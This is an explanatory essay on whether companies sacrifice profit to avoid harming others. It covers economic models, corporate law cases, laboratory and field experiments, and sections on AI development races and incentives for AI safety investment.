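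Other critics question the psychology. In a 2007 model by the economist David Baron, people get a warm glow from doing good, and prosocial bidders do buy dirty companies and clean them up. Hart and Zingales tested their result against two other kinds of conscience, including a consequentialist one. A consequentialist feels as guilty about damage she fails to prevent as about damage she causes, but still only in proportion to her shareholding. With a saving of 20 and damage of 50, she would launch a clean-up bid only if her λ multiplied by her existing share of the company exceeded 0.4. Even with a λ of 1, she would need to own more than 40 percent of the company already, and few investors own that much.

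The second kind of shareholder follows Kant and acts only as she could want everyone to act. She treats her own sale as if it decided the outcome, so she refuses an offer of 110 if her λ is above 0.2, and any offer the bidder could afford if her λ is above 0.4. Enough such people would end amoral drift, but Hart and Zingales point out that they would also end free riding and the sale of overpriced used cars. Both still happen, so it is safe to assume that such people are rare.

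A moral objection remains even if the psychology is right. The farmers downstream have no vote, and their losses count only as much as the shareholders care about them. If the median shareholder's λ is 0.3, shareholders vote for the dirty process, although society would be $30 million better off with the clean one. Votes also go with shares, so a rich person's conscience counts for more. Mejia and Bonaldi (2025), in *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, criticise the account's normative assumptions and set out principles that any shareholder-centred proposal must satisfy to be ethically legitimate. This objection does little to weaken the model as a forecast, though, because if shareholders control the company, their λ affects its decisions whether or not it should.

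### Competition, market power and founders

Andrei Shleifer, an economist at Harvard, argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that competition spreads conduct that people often blame on greed. A firm that employs children or bribes officials has lower costs and can charge less. Its rivals must match its prices, which lowers their owners' incomes. Shleifer treated ethical conduct as something people buy more of as they get richer, so owners who earn less become less willing to pay for it. He also thought competition might improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer.

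Hart and Zingales find that competition need not change which process owners choose. Suppose the company sells 10 million units at $20 each, and a unit costs $8 to make with the dirty process and $10 with the clean one. Profits are then $120 million and $100 million, as before. If competition pushes the price down to $12, they fall to $40 million and $20 million. The difference is still $20 million, so the threshold is still 0.4, and owners whose λ has not changed will make the same choice.

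If the price falls to $9, the clean process cannot cover its costs, so choosing clean means closing down. The owners would then give up a dirty profit of only $10 million, so competition has made the clean choice cheaper for them, and the threshold falls to 0.2. Hart and Zingales use this to qualify the common claim that competition drives out good behaviour, but they list several things their calculation leaves out. Managers and workers may care more about the company's survival than about the river. Shareholders may also become less generous as they become poorer, as Shleifer argues. In the example, an owner whose λ drops from 0.5 to 0.3 when the price falls to $12 switches to the dirty process, even though the threshold has not moved.

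The forecast for the river is worse than you would expect from the threshold of 0.2. A dye works that closes does no damage itself, but rivals using the dirty process may make the dye it would have made. The surviving firms are then the ones that chose the dirty process.

A company with market power can choose a cleaner process and stay in business. If it can keep its price at $20, it can pay for the cleaner process and still earn $100 million. If dirty rivals have driven the price down to $8, a clean company loses $2 on every unit and needs continued outside funding. But market power does not make owners care about running a cleaner business. The owners of a monopoly still need a λ above 0.4 to choose the cleaner process, and the same profits can also cover waste or fund a museum.

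Founders can protect a clean policy in other ways. They can keep most of the votes while selling most of the shares, as the founders of Google and Facebook did. They can also write a mission into the company's charter, or leave a large block of shares to a foundation, as the founder of the brewer Carlsberg did. If a founder locks in the clean process before selling, investors will pay 100 rather than 120 for the company, so the founder bears the whole cost at the start.

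Hart and Zingales doubt that any of these methods is reliable. Courts may not enforce a vague mission, and a board that nobody can remove may prove incompetent. Control protects a founder with a λ of 0 just as well as one with a λ of 1.

### Racing to build AI

In an AI race, a company that slows down may lose much more than a few sales. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

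A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races that it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

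s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if that number is above 1.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 60 percent with five teams and to zero with two. So the risk falls if rivals merge or share in each other's success.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same values of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team knows only its own capability or both capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also cuts safety. People may behave similarly, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026)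 were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind.

These teams need not be indifferent to their own risks, since the winner takes the risk even though it would lose everything in a disaster. The payoffs also leave out everyone outside the race, so even the level of safety that is best for the teams as a group could be too low for the public.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing that the earlier model combines: a company that speeds up has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan works through a numerical example in which three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main inputs are judgments from a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,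 so the results show how the incentives interact but are not estimates of the actual risk.

In this calibration the companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed one common rule on how much computing power goes into research, chosen only to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent. Removing the prize for speed, with each company still bearing only part of the danger, would lower the chance to 12 percent. Keeping the prize but having each company count all the danger from its own research would lower it to 33 percent. The two reasons for racing reinforce each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risk for the same prize.

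Restraint by a single company achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly, if at all. Requiring more safety work helps, but in Gan's model the companies respond by racing faster. When every company must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

### When safety pays for itself

For more ordinary failures, companies may invest in safety because accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. The provider suffers no direct loss, but agencies will pay more for a safer model.

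The provider invests in safety first and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then pays for enough further safety training to reach the level it wants. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but the total never falls. The provider may still do too little, because its work benefits every agency and it gets only part of that gain through bargaining. Together the agencies would be willing to pay more, but each negotiates its own fee.

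Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Taking those customers benefits the agency but not the industry, so agencies invest more than they would if they maximised their joint profit. With five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the whole industry.

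But investment can exceed what the industry would like and still be small. Competition also shrinks each agency's business, so it benefits from safer software on fewer sales. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five makes a given saving worth about a third less to each, and their own investment falls. If there are enough agencies, the provider's investment takes over, because one round of training serves all of them.

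Regulators can raise investment in safety in several ways, assuming they enforce their rules perfectly. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot raises investment only if the agencies don't already meet it. An audit that requires more of the provider may lead the agencies to invest less, but total safety does not fall. Very strict rules can drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies to do without AI. Fines make accidents more expensive, so they increase safety and reduce profits. Subsidies increase both, at the public's expense. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the agencies for the risk it takes on.

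All this is strategic responsibility, since nobody in the model gives up expected profit for anyone else. Harm to outsiders affects a company's choices only if it leads to a fine or a loss of reputation. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, though an appendix includes it. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and people who neither buy from the companies nor work with them. It supports some optimism about chatbots that give bad advice, but not about an AI system that helps someone attack a hospital, if the developer expects never to pay for the damage.

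### A delayed release

Hart and Zingales's rule can show how a rival affects a developer's willingness to delay a release, though they did not apply it to AI and the numbers here are invented. Suppose that delaying a model for more safety work costs its developer $20 million and averts $50 million of expected harm to outsiders. With no rival, the owners delay if their λ is above 20/50, or 0.4. If a competitor will release a similar model anyway and cause half of that harm, the delay averts only $25 million and the threshold doubles to 0.8. If the competitor would cause more than 60 percent of the harm, the threshold is above 1, and even perfectly public-spirited owners would refuse to delay.

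That calculation assumes that owners count only the harm they can change. People who feel responsible for all the harm their own product does might still count the full $50 million and keep to the threshold of 0.4. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable for a company with dirty competitors to do harm that others would do anyway, but they leave the question open. A developer that wants to release its model also has an incentive to believe that its rivals are about to release theirs.

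A rule that binds both companies reduces the developer's loss from delaying and increases the harm averted. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million is business that the developer would lose to its competitor by waiting alone. If both companies have to wait, the delay costs the developer only $5 million and averts the full $50 million of harm, so the threshold falls to 0.1. Owners with a λ of 0.3 would therefore refuse to delay alone but would have good reason to support a law that made everyone delay.

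## What company law allows and requires

Directors and critics of business often say that the law obliges directors to maximise profit. If they are right, the board of the dye works has no choice about its $2 million filter. In the United States, directors' duties come from the law of the state that chartered the company, wherever its factories are. Most large public companies have chosen Delaware, whose specialist Court of Chancery hears company disputes without a jury.

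### Henry Ford's dividend

The usual authority for the claim is a case from another state, the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). In the year to the summer of 1916, the Ford Motor Company earned about $60 million, and it then held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the shares, stopped paying special dividends. He planned to double the factory and build a smelter, and he cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could have sold all it made at the old price. By cutting the price, the company gave up at least $48 million a year. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. Ford had announced that his ambition was to employ more men and help them build up their lives, and the judges inferred from his testimony that he thought the company had made too much money.

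The court held that directors may choose how to earn a profit for stockholders but may not replace that purpose with another, and it upheld an order to pay a dividend of about $19 million. It refused to stop Ford's expansion, because judges "are not business experts" and the larger business might eventually be profitable. It also let Ford keep its lower car price and accepted incidental spending on employees, such as building them a hospital.

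Rhee (2023) calls the court's statement that a business corporation exists primarily for stockholders' profit a gratuitous remark. Mark Roe's *Dodge v. Ford: What Happened and Why?* (2021) questions whether Ford was sacrificing profit at all. The company had a very profitable monopoly and needed cash for its new River Rouge factory. It paid high wages to keep unions out and to motivate workers on the new assembly line. If Ford had told the court that he was protecting monopoly profits, he would have damaged the brand with workers and car buyers. On this account, he presented a good investment as a gift, so there may have been little generosity at issue in the best-known case against corporate generosity.

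### The business judgment rule

American courts seldom ask whether a board made the right decision. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed the decision would serve the company. A shareholder can overcome this presumption by showing, for example, that the directors stood to gain personally. Otherwise, a judge asks only whether someone could rationally think the decision was good for the company. Courts defer to directors because judges know less about business, and because they worry that directors who could lose their savings over an honest mistake would avoid taking risks.

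In *A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* (1953), shareholders objected that a maker of valves and fire hydrants had given $1,500 to Princeton University. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the gift. The company's president had testified that it would bring goodwill and that business needed university graduates. The judges went further, arguing that companies, which now held much of the wealth that individuals used to give away, had taken on some of the duties of citizens. But they noted that the gift was modest and that the directors had not chosen a pet charity for personal reasons.

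*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) shows how little a board has to prove. The Chicago Cubs were losing money and had the only major-league baseball ground without floodlights. Philip Wrigley, the club's president and owner of about 80 percent of its shares, refused to install them. William Shlensky, a minority shareholder, sued, alleging that Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and night games would spoil the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeal court upheld the dismissal of the case before trial. The judges themselves suggested a business reason for the refusal, which was that a run-down neighbourhood might keep fans away and reduce the value of the ground.

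The directors of the dye works could make at least as good a case. They could record in the minutes that cleaner water might help them recruit chemists or prevent future regulation, and a shareholder would have to prove that they did not believe this.

Buying the filter can still be improper. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when someone sues. The standard of conduct requires directors to try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and allows them to look after other people only as a means to that end. Directors who know that the filter will never pay for itself break this standard by buying it, but under the business judgment rule a court will almost certainly not hold them liable.

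The rule equally protects a board that decides against the filter, provided that the discharge is legal. In Delaware, directors who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal to the company, however much it earns. If the regulator banned the discharge, the board could not choose to keep polluting and pay the fines. Laster rejects the argument, made by some scholars, that a company may treat a fine as a price and break a regulation whenever the profit exceeds the penalty.

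### When the business reason runs out

Directors have much less freedom when they sell the company. In 1985 the cosmetics firm Revlon was resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride, which had offered $56.25 a share and promised to top any rival. Revlon's directors agreed to sell to Forstmann Little for $57.25, on terms that would end the auction, partly because Forstmann promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1986 that they had breached their duty. A board may help creditors or workers if stockholders also benefit. But stockholders who have sold their shares for cash do not benefit from any goodwill this earns, so the directors' only job was to get the best price.

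Suppose the owners of the dye works are selling it for cash, and one bidder offers $101 million while another offers $100 million and promises to fit the filter. If the bids are otherwise equal, the directors have to take the $101 million. But they do not have to put the company up for sale. In the Airgas case of 2011, the Court of Chancery let directors keep a poison pill against a bid they honestly thought too low, although some shareholders wanted to accept it. A board can therefore resist the kind of bidder who drives amoral drift, as long as it justifies doing so by the company's long-term value.

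Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist, which published most advertisements free, and they had little interest in earning more. When eBay, which owned 28 percent of the company, launched a competing site, they adopted a poison pill and other measures against eBay. They told the court that they wanted to preserve craigslist's public-service culture even after their deaths. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler struck down the pill, though he did not order them to charge for advertisements. He held that people who form a for-profit company and accept an outsider's investment may not defend a policy of deliberately not maximising the company's value for stockholders.

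Henry Ford and the owners of craigslist both got into legal trouble after announcing that they had aims other than profit. Directors are safer describing a pollution filter as an investment than as a gift, so board minutes probably understate how often firms sacrifice profit.

### Whether directors owe a duty to the whole economy

James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, tried to use shareholder primacy as an argument against externalities, the harms a company does to others. Most of Meta's public shares belong to institutions that own a little of almost everything. McRitchie argued that if Meta makes money in ways that damage the rest of the economy, these investors may lose more on their other shares than they gain on Meta. He cited press reports that the company knew Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls and did not act because it needed young users. He concluded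 that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of the whole market. The argument has some force, because an investor who owned both a dye works and the farms downstream would want the dye works to filter its waste.

Laster dismissed the case. Directors serve shareholders only as investors in that one company, a principle he traced through two centuries of decisions. He also doubted that the change would help the public as much as McRitchie hoped. An investor who owns every firm in an industry may gain if the firms stop competing and raise prices. And if Delaware tried to regulate externalities through its company law, firms that objected could incorporate in another state. Founders who agree with McRitchie can write his rule into their company's charter.

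CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) finds the result unsurprising but objects that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may voluntarily do about externalities.

### Elhauge, Strine and Stout

Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005) that managers have always had discretion to give up some profit. Courts cannot forbid this because they cannot distinguish a sacrifice from a long-term investment. Elhauge thought they should not want to forbid it either, because the people around managers may shame them for polluting a river, while distant shareholders feel none of that pressure. If managers had to maximize shareholders' profit, he argued, moral disapproval would have much less influence on companies.

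Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks that people who look to directors for social responsibility misunderstand who has power over them. Only stockholders elect directors, and in a solvent company only stockholders can sue on its behalf. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), he wrote that directors must therefore make stockholders' welfare their only goal, within the limits of their discretion, and that anyone who wants to protect workers or the environment should press for regulation. But by 2021, according to Laster, Strine thought that companies had used their power to weaken regulation, and he had more sympathy for people who wanted to change company law itself.

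Lynn Stout, who taught law at Cornell, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that companies have no legal duty to maximise profit. She wrote that the sentence in the Ford case was a passing remark, that the Revlon rule covers only companies whose owners are giving up control, and that shareholders own shares rather than the company. The craigslist decision is hard to reconcile with her argument, because craigslist was not for sale.

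Strine is more persuasive about what directors owe, at least in Delaware. But predicting how firms will behave depends on what happens to directors who quietly buy the filter, and Elhauge and Stout are right that such directors usually face no consequences.

### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013 Delaware has also let founders form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's business both now use this form. If the dye works adopted it and named clean rivers as its benefit, the directors could buy the filter and say openly that it would never pay for itself.

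They could also decide against it. The statute does not set how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors comply if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment might approve. A board that seriously considered the river and still kept its $2 million would very probably meet that standard.

The farmers downstream could not challenge that decision, because the directors owe them no duty they can enforce. Only stockholders, who would pay for the filter, can sue over the balance. Together they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

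The duty to report is light too. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its goals for the public benefit, the standards by which it measures progress, and its own assessment of the results. It does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. Since 2020, the company has been able to become an ordinary one again with the approval of its board and a simple majority of the shares.

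### The British rule

Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires the directors of every company to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must also "have regard" to employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, among other matters. Directors who never consider whether their factory pollutes a river breach this duty, but those who consider it and then decide against installing a filter probably do not.

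Large companies must publish a yearly statement of how their directors had regard to these matters. Enforcement again falls to shareholders, who need a court's permission to pursue a claim on the company's behalf. ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, sought permission to sue the oil company's directors over their handling of climate risk. The High Court refused in 2023, and the judge would not second-guess how the directors had weighed that risk against other considerations.

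### Permission and incentive

Directors have so much freedom that the fear of losing in court cannot fully explain why most of them focus on profit. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, attribute much of this focus to business norms. Decades of academic work in law and finance have taught directors that their duty to shareholders means maximising share value.

The funds that hold most of those shares have made similar promises to their own clients. Hart and Zingales read the voting guidelines of five large fund companies and found that four of them, including BlackRock and Vanguard, committed themselves to economic or shareholder value. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held that the "benefits" private pension managers must pursue are financial, so employers hesitate to offer their staff a fund with any other aim. Small shareholders who want the filter can propose a resolution,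 but the board can usually ignore it even if it wins a majority.

Directors also have their own money at stake. Meta requires its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its shares, and Delaware judges generally approve of such holdings because they give directors the same interest as other stockholders. A chief executive who owned 1 percent of the dye works would lose $20,000 by fitting the filter, and she would be about as safe from a lawsuit whether or not she fitted it.

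## Experiments and surveys on whether people will pay for responsible conduct

Any money the dye works loses on its filter has to come from its customers, workers, shareholders or managers. Economic models can show how much these people would have to care, but not how much they do. Experimenters get closer to measuring this by offering people real money to let a harm happen and counting how many take it.

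### Mice and leprosy patients

In the best-known of these experiments, Falk and Szech (*Morals and Markets*, 2013) offered students a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones students saved. Before choosing, the students watched a video of mice suffocating. When they decided alone, 46 percent took the money.

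Other students bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20. If they reached a deal, a mouse died. According to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013), 72 percent were willing to trade, and 76 percent when nine sellers faced seven buyers. In the larger market, the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10.

Falk and Szech concluded from an experiment that markets erode moral values. Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, thought this conclusion was too strong. They argued that markets can also punish bad conduct, since a shop that turns away certain groups of customers earns less, and that the experiment did not show which other institution would do better. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, claimed that the results supported exactly the opposite interpretation.

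In their reply to Luetge and Rusch, Falk and Szech said that they wanted to know what happens to third parties, who are affected by a trade but take no part in it, and that they were not questioning market economies as such. They suggested that traders see other people trading and take it to be normal, and that the two sides of a deal share the guilt. In a large market, traders can also tell themselves that if they refuse a deal, somebody else will make it, which Falk and Szech call the "replacement logic". The owners of a dye works whose rivals pollute can reason, perhaps correctly, in the same way.

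A weakness of the experiment was that students who decided alone chose once, while traders had ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted a seller as willing if he would accept €10 or less in any round, and someone with a 10 percent chance of giving in each time has a 65 percent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir therefore tested both the market and the individual choice with one round and with ten. Their 404 decision-makers, students in Zurich, could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. They reproduced the original gap between traders and people who decided alone, but found that it was caused by repetition rather than the market.

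That rebuts this particular criticism of markets, but it offers little reassurance to the towns downstream, because firms face the same temptations repeatedly. If the filter costs money to run, managers have to decide every year to keep it on, and one bad year may lead them to switch it off.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir also asked 62 other students how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs and let the donation lapse. All but one expected disapproval. The students who took the money probably knew that others would disapprove, so a survey of their opinions would have predicted their behavior poorly.

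### A market with a cleaner product

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a laboratory market that resembles the dye trade much more closely than killing a mouse for cash does. Sellers could make a cheap product that took money from a third party, or a more expensive one that did less harm or none. Buyers then chose between the products on offer.

In Switzerland, many buyers kept paying extra for the harmless product, and many sellers kept supplying it, even when more sellers competed or buyers had less information about the product. In China, harmful products took a significantly larger share of the market, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, buyers were less considerate than people who faced a comparable choice alone.

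The main result has so far held up in the one repeat of the experiment recorded in FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The repeat also tested whether people care less when a harm is spread thinly over many victims, as it is on the river, and found only a slight difference. In another laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber raised some consumers' incomes, and the share of responsible purchases went up. That fits Shleifer's assumption that people buy more ethical conduct as they get richer.

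Responsible sellers have an easier time in these laboratory markets than in most real ones, because buyers learn about the harm from the instructions. Shoppers who buy a blue shirt aren't told about the river polluted by the dye, and the people who do know about the pollution don't buy dye.

### Forty-five versions of one question

To see how much the many small choices in designing an experiment matter, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs at the same time, randomly assigning 18,123 people among them.

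The designs varied widely. In one experiment, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for pay. In the competitive version, they earned another £0.70 if they reported more correct answers than a randomly chosen rival, which gave them a further reason to lie. In another experiment, whoever did best in a group of 25 at a tedious computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

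Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 of a standard deviation (researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect). If you picked a competitor and a non-competitor at random, the non-competitor would have behaved better about 52 times in 100. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour, and two that it improved it. In the half of the designs that the teams themselves had rated highest for quality, the evidence for an average effect was too weak to count even as suggestive.

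The variation in results between designs is more troubling than the average result. Huber and his colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen design could plausibly produce anything from a fairly large harmful effect to a moderate benefit. So neither the design with mice nor the one with leprosy patients can settle the matter on its own.

The experiments also do not show that competition has little effect on how firms behave. They test whether competing makes a person less scrupulous, but leave out the cost advantage that worried Shleifer. A participant who reports her score honestly may lose £0.70, but she is not replaced in the experiment by someone who lies.

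### Letting someone else decide

Very few people in a large company have to choose personally between making money and protecting a river. Shareholders leave the choice to fund managers, who leave it to boards, who leave it to executives. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested how delegating a decision affects who gets blamed for it.

Students in Zurich played a game in groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth 3 francs. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and player B and 1 each to the other two. He could also let B decide, who gained as much as he did from the unfair split. One of the other two could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

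When A chose the unfair split himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When he passed the decision to B and B chose it, A lost 1.31 and B lost 3.96. The players seem to have expected this, since the share of A players who delegated rose from 17 percent when nobody could punish them to 56 percent when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split themselves.

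In one variant, A could not choose the unfair split himself and could get it only by delegating to B. Even so, the losers punished A by an average of 1.53 points, not significantly more than before. When A delegated to the roll of a die, he lost 2.98 points, so delegating to chance protected him less than delegating to a person. In a version with ten rounds, players delegated more as they gained experience, while the losers went on punishing mainly B.

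The owners of the dye works are in much the same position as A. They might be ashamed to vote for polluting the river, but they can appoint a manager, tie her bonus to profit and never ask about the discharge. If the pollution becomes public, people will be angry mostly at her. This is another explanation, besides Hart and Zingales's model, for why decent people own shares in dirty companies.

In the experiment, punishment still made fair splits more common when players could delegate, raising their share from 20 to 61 percent of groups. But the losers knew who had decided what. People who live by a polluted river seldom know this, and it is hard to say whether they would blame the owners more than the students blamed player A, or just give up.

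### Customers and workers

In field experiments, researchers observe people shopping or working as usual, often without telling them they are being studied. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, labeled coffee in an American grocery chain's stores. Some bags carried the Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for growers, and others carried a label that made no such promise. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10 percent with the Fair Trade label.

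The researchers then raised prices. Buyers of the more expensive coffee accepted an 8 percent increase, but when the price of the cheaper coffee rose by 9 percent, its sales fell by 30 percent, which would reduce a shop's revenue from it by about 24 percent. So some customers will pay for a firm to behave well, and a firm that can identify them can make a living from them. The rest like the label as long as it is free, so a firm that sells to them has to cover the cost of responsible conduct some other way.

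Some of the reward for responsible conduct may come from workers. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real company and hired people to do data work. Advertising the work as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by 25 percent, about the same effect as a 36 percent wage increase. The workers it attracted were also more productive and made fewer mistakes. A company with a good reputation can therefore get better staff for the same money, at least for short jobs of this kind. People choosing a long-term job have more to consider, so the effect may differ for them.

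But a firm's good works can also make its staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 3,000 people and told some of them that the firm was giving to charity. The number who cheated the firm by shirking their main task rose by 20 percent. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to do something bad. The workers seem to have taken some credit for the company's donation.

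The two results are compatible, since one is mostly about who applies for a job and the other is about what people do once hired. Together they make the benefit of a good reputation uncertain for the dye works, even where staff clearly care about it. Any gain the works does get from its staff also makes the filter less of a sacrifice.

### Investors who pay the same for less

In Hart and Zingales's model, an owner who cares about damage will give up more profit to prevent more damage. Someone who would pay $100 to keep one tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air should pay much more to keep out ten.

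Heeb, Kölbel, Paetzold and Zeisberger (2023), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, offered private investors a choice between a conventional fund and a sustainable one, and measured how much they would pay for the sustainable one. One version of the sustainable fund saved ten times as much carbon dioxide as the other. Investors were willing to pay a substantial amount for sustainability, but neither they nor people who already specialised in investing for social impact paid significantly more for the tenfold saving. Investors paid more for the better fund only when they saw several sustainable funds side by side. They reported positive feelings about choosing a sustainable fund regardless of its impact, and the researchers concluded that investors were paying mainly for those feelings.

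This weakens the hope that shareholders will pay for the filter. Suppose the works could plant some trees by the car park for $20,000 instead. If its investors respond as these did, and see no other company to compare it with, they may reward the trees about as well as the filter. Investors are willing to pay for responsible conduct, but a firm can satisfy them cheaply, and competition for their money will tend to favour the firms that do.

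### What managers say about themselves

Most of the evidence on finance directors comes from surveys, because no one has been able to run experiments on hundreds of them with large sums at stake. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at American companies, about how they managed reported profits. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project to meet a target, even at a small cost in value, and 78 percent would give up some economic value to make earnings look smoother.

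These executives were admitting to something their own shareholders would dislike, which makes their answers easier to believe than survey claims of virtue. By their account, managers have room to sacrifice long-run profit and do so, though not for the public's benefit. The answers are evidence against Friedman's prediction that markets quickly punish any departure from profit. They also weaken the case for strategic responsibility, because a manager facing a weak quarter will tend to postpone spending such as a filter that would pay for itself in six years.

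Professional investors describe themselves in a similar way. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, surveyed 509 managers of share portfolios, from both ordinary funds and funds sold as sustainable. Most considered companies' environmental and social record, but mainly because they thought it affected returns. Few would accept lower returns for a better record, and many of those who would not cited their duty to clients.

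For *Selfish Corporations* (2024), Colonnelli, Gormsen and McQuade surveyed a large sample of Americans in 2020 and found a widespread feeling that big companies should behave better than they do. Respondents first prompted to think about corporate responsibility were less willing to support corporate bailouts. Even a message praising companies' good conduct could lower support, apparently because it reminded people of a subject on which they already thought badly of business. Firms that neglect the public may therefore lose public support when they need political help. But respondents did not have to pay higher prices to express their views, and their discontent may do more to get a law passed than to change what people buy.

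### How staff at AI companies win the argument

Responsible AI is the industry's name for work such as testing a system for unfair results, protecting privacy, explaining its decisions and documenting how it was built. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work.

Before about 2022, fairness testing often depended on one determined employee, and some teams found biases by accident. More recent studies describe standard procedures, specialist jobs and internal audits, and in a few companies good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

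Yet in more than 120 of the studies, practitioners said that their companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Their teams were short of staff and had to fit their tests into product teams' timetables. Managers often resisted requests that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups were worse than large companies because they were struggling to survive and had little time for anything else.

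Practitioners named four arguments that might persuade their managers:

- better tools would make the work take less effort;
- it would protect long-term profit and the company's reputation;
- customers were asking for it;
- the law required it, or soon would.

Each of these is a reason why the work would pay, cost little or be compulsory. None is that a manager should accept a loss because other people would otherwise be hurt. Many practitioners evidently believe this, but they do not seem to say it when they want a budget. Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also identify risks in arguing this way. A company that has adopted fairness testing for its image may do only the tests that outsiders will see, and some companies applied their ethical rules only where these suited the business.

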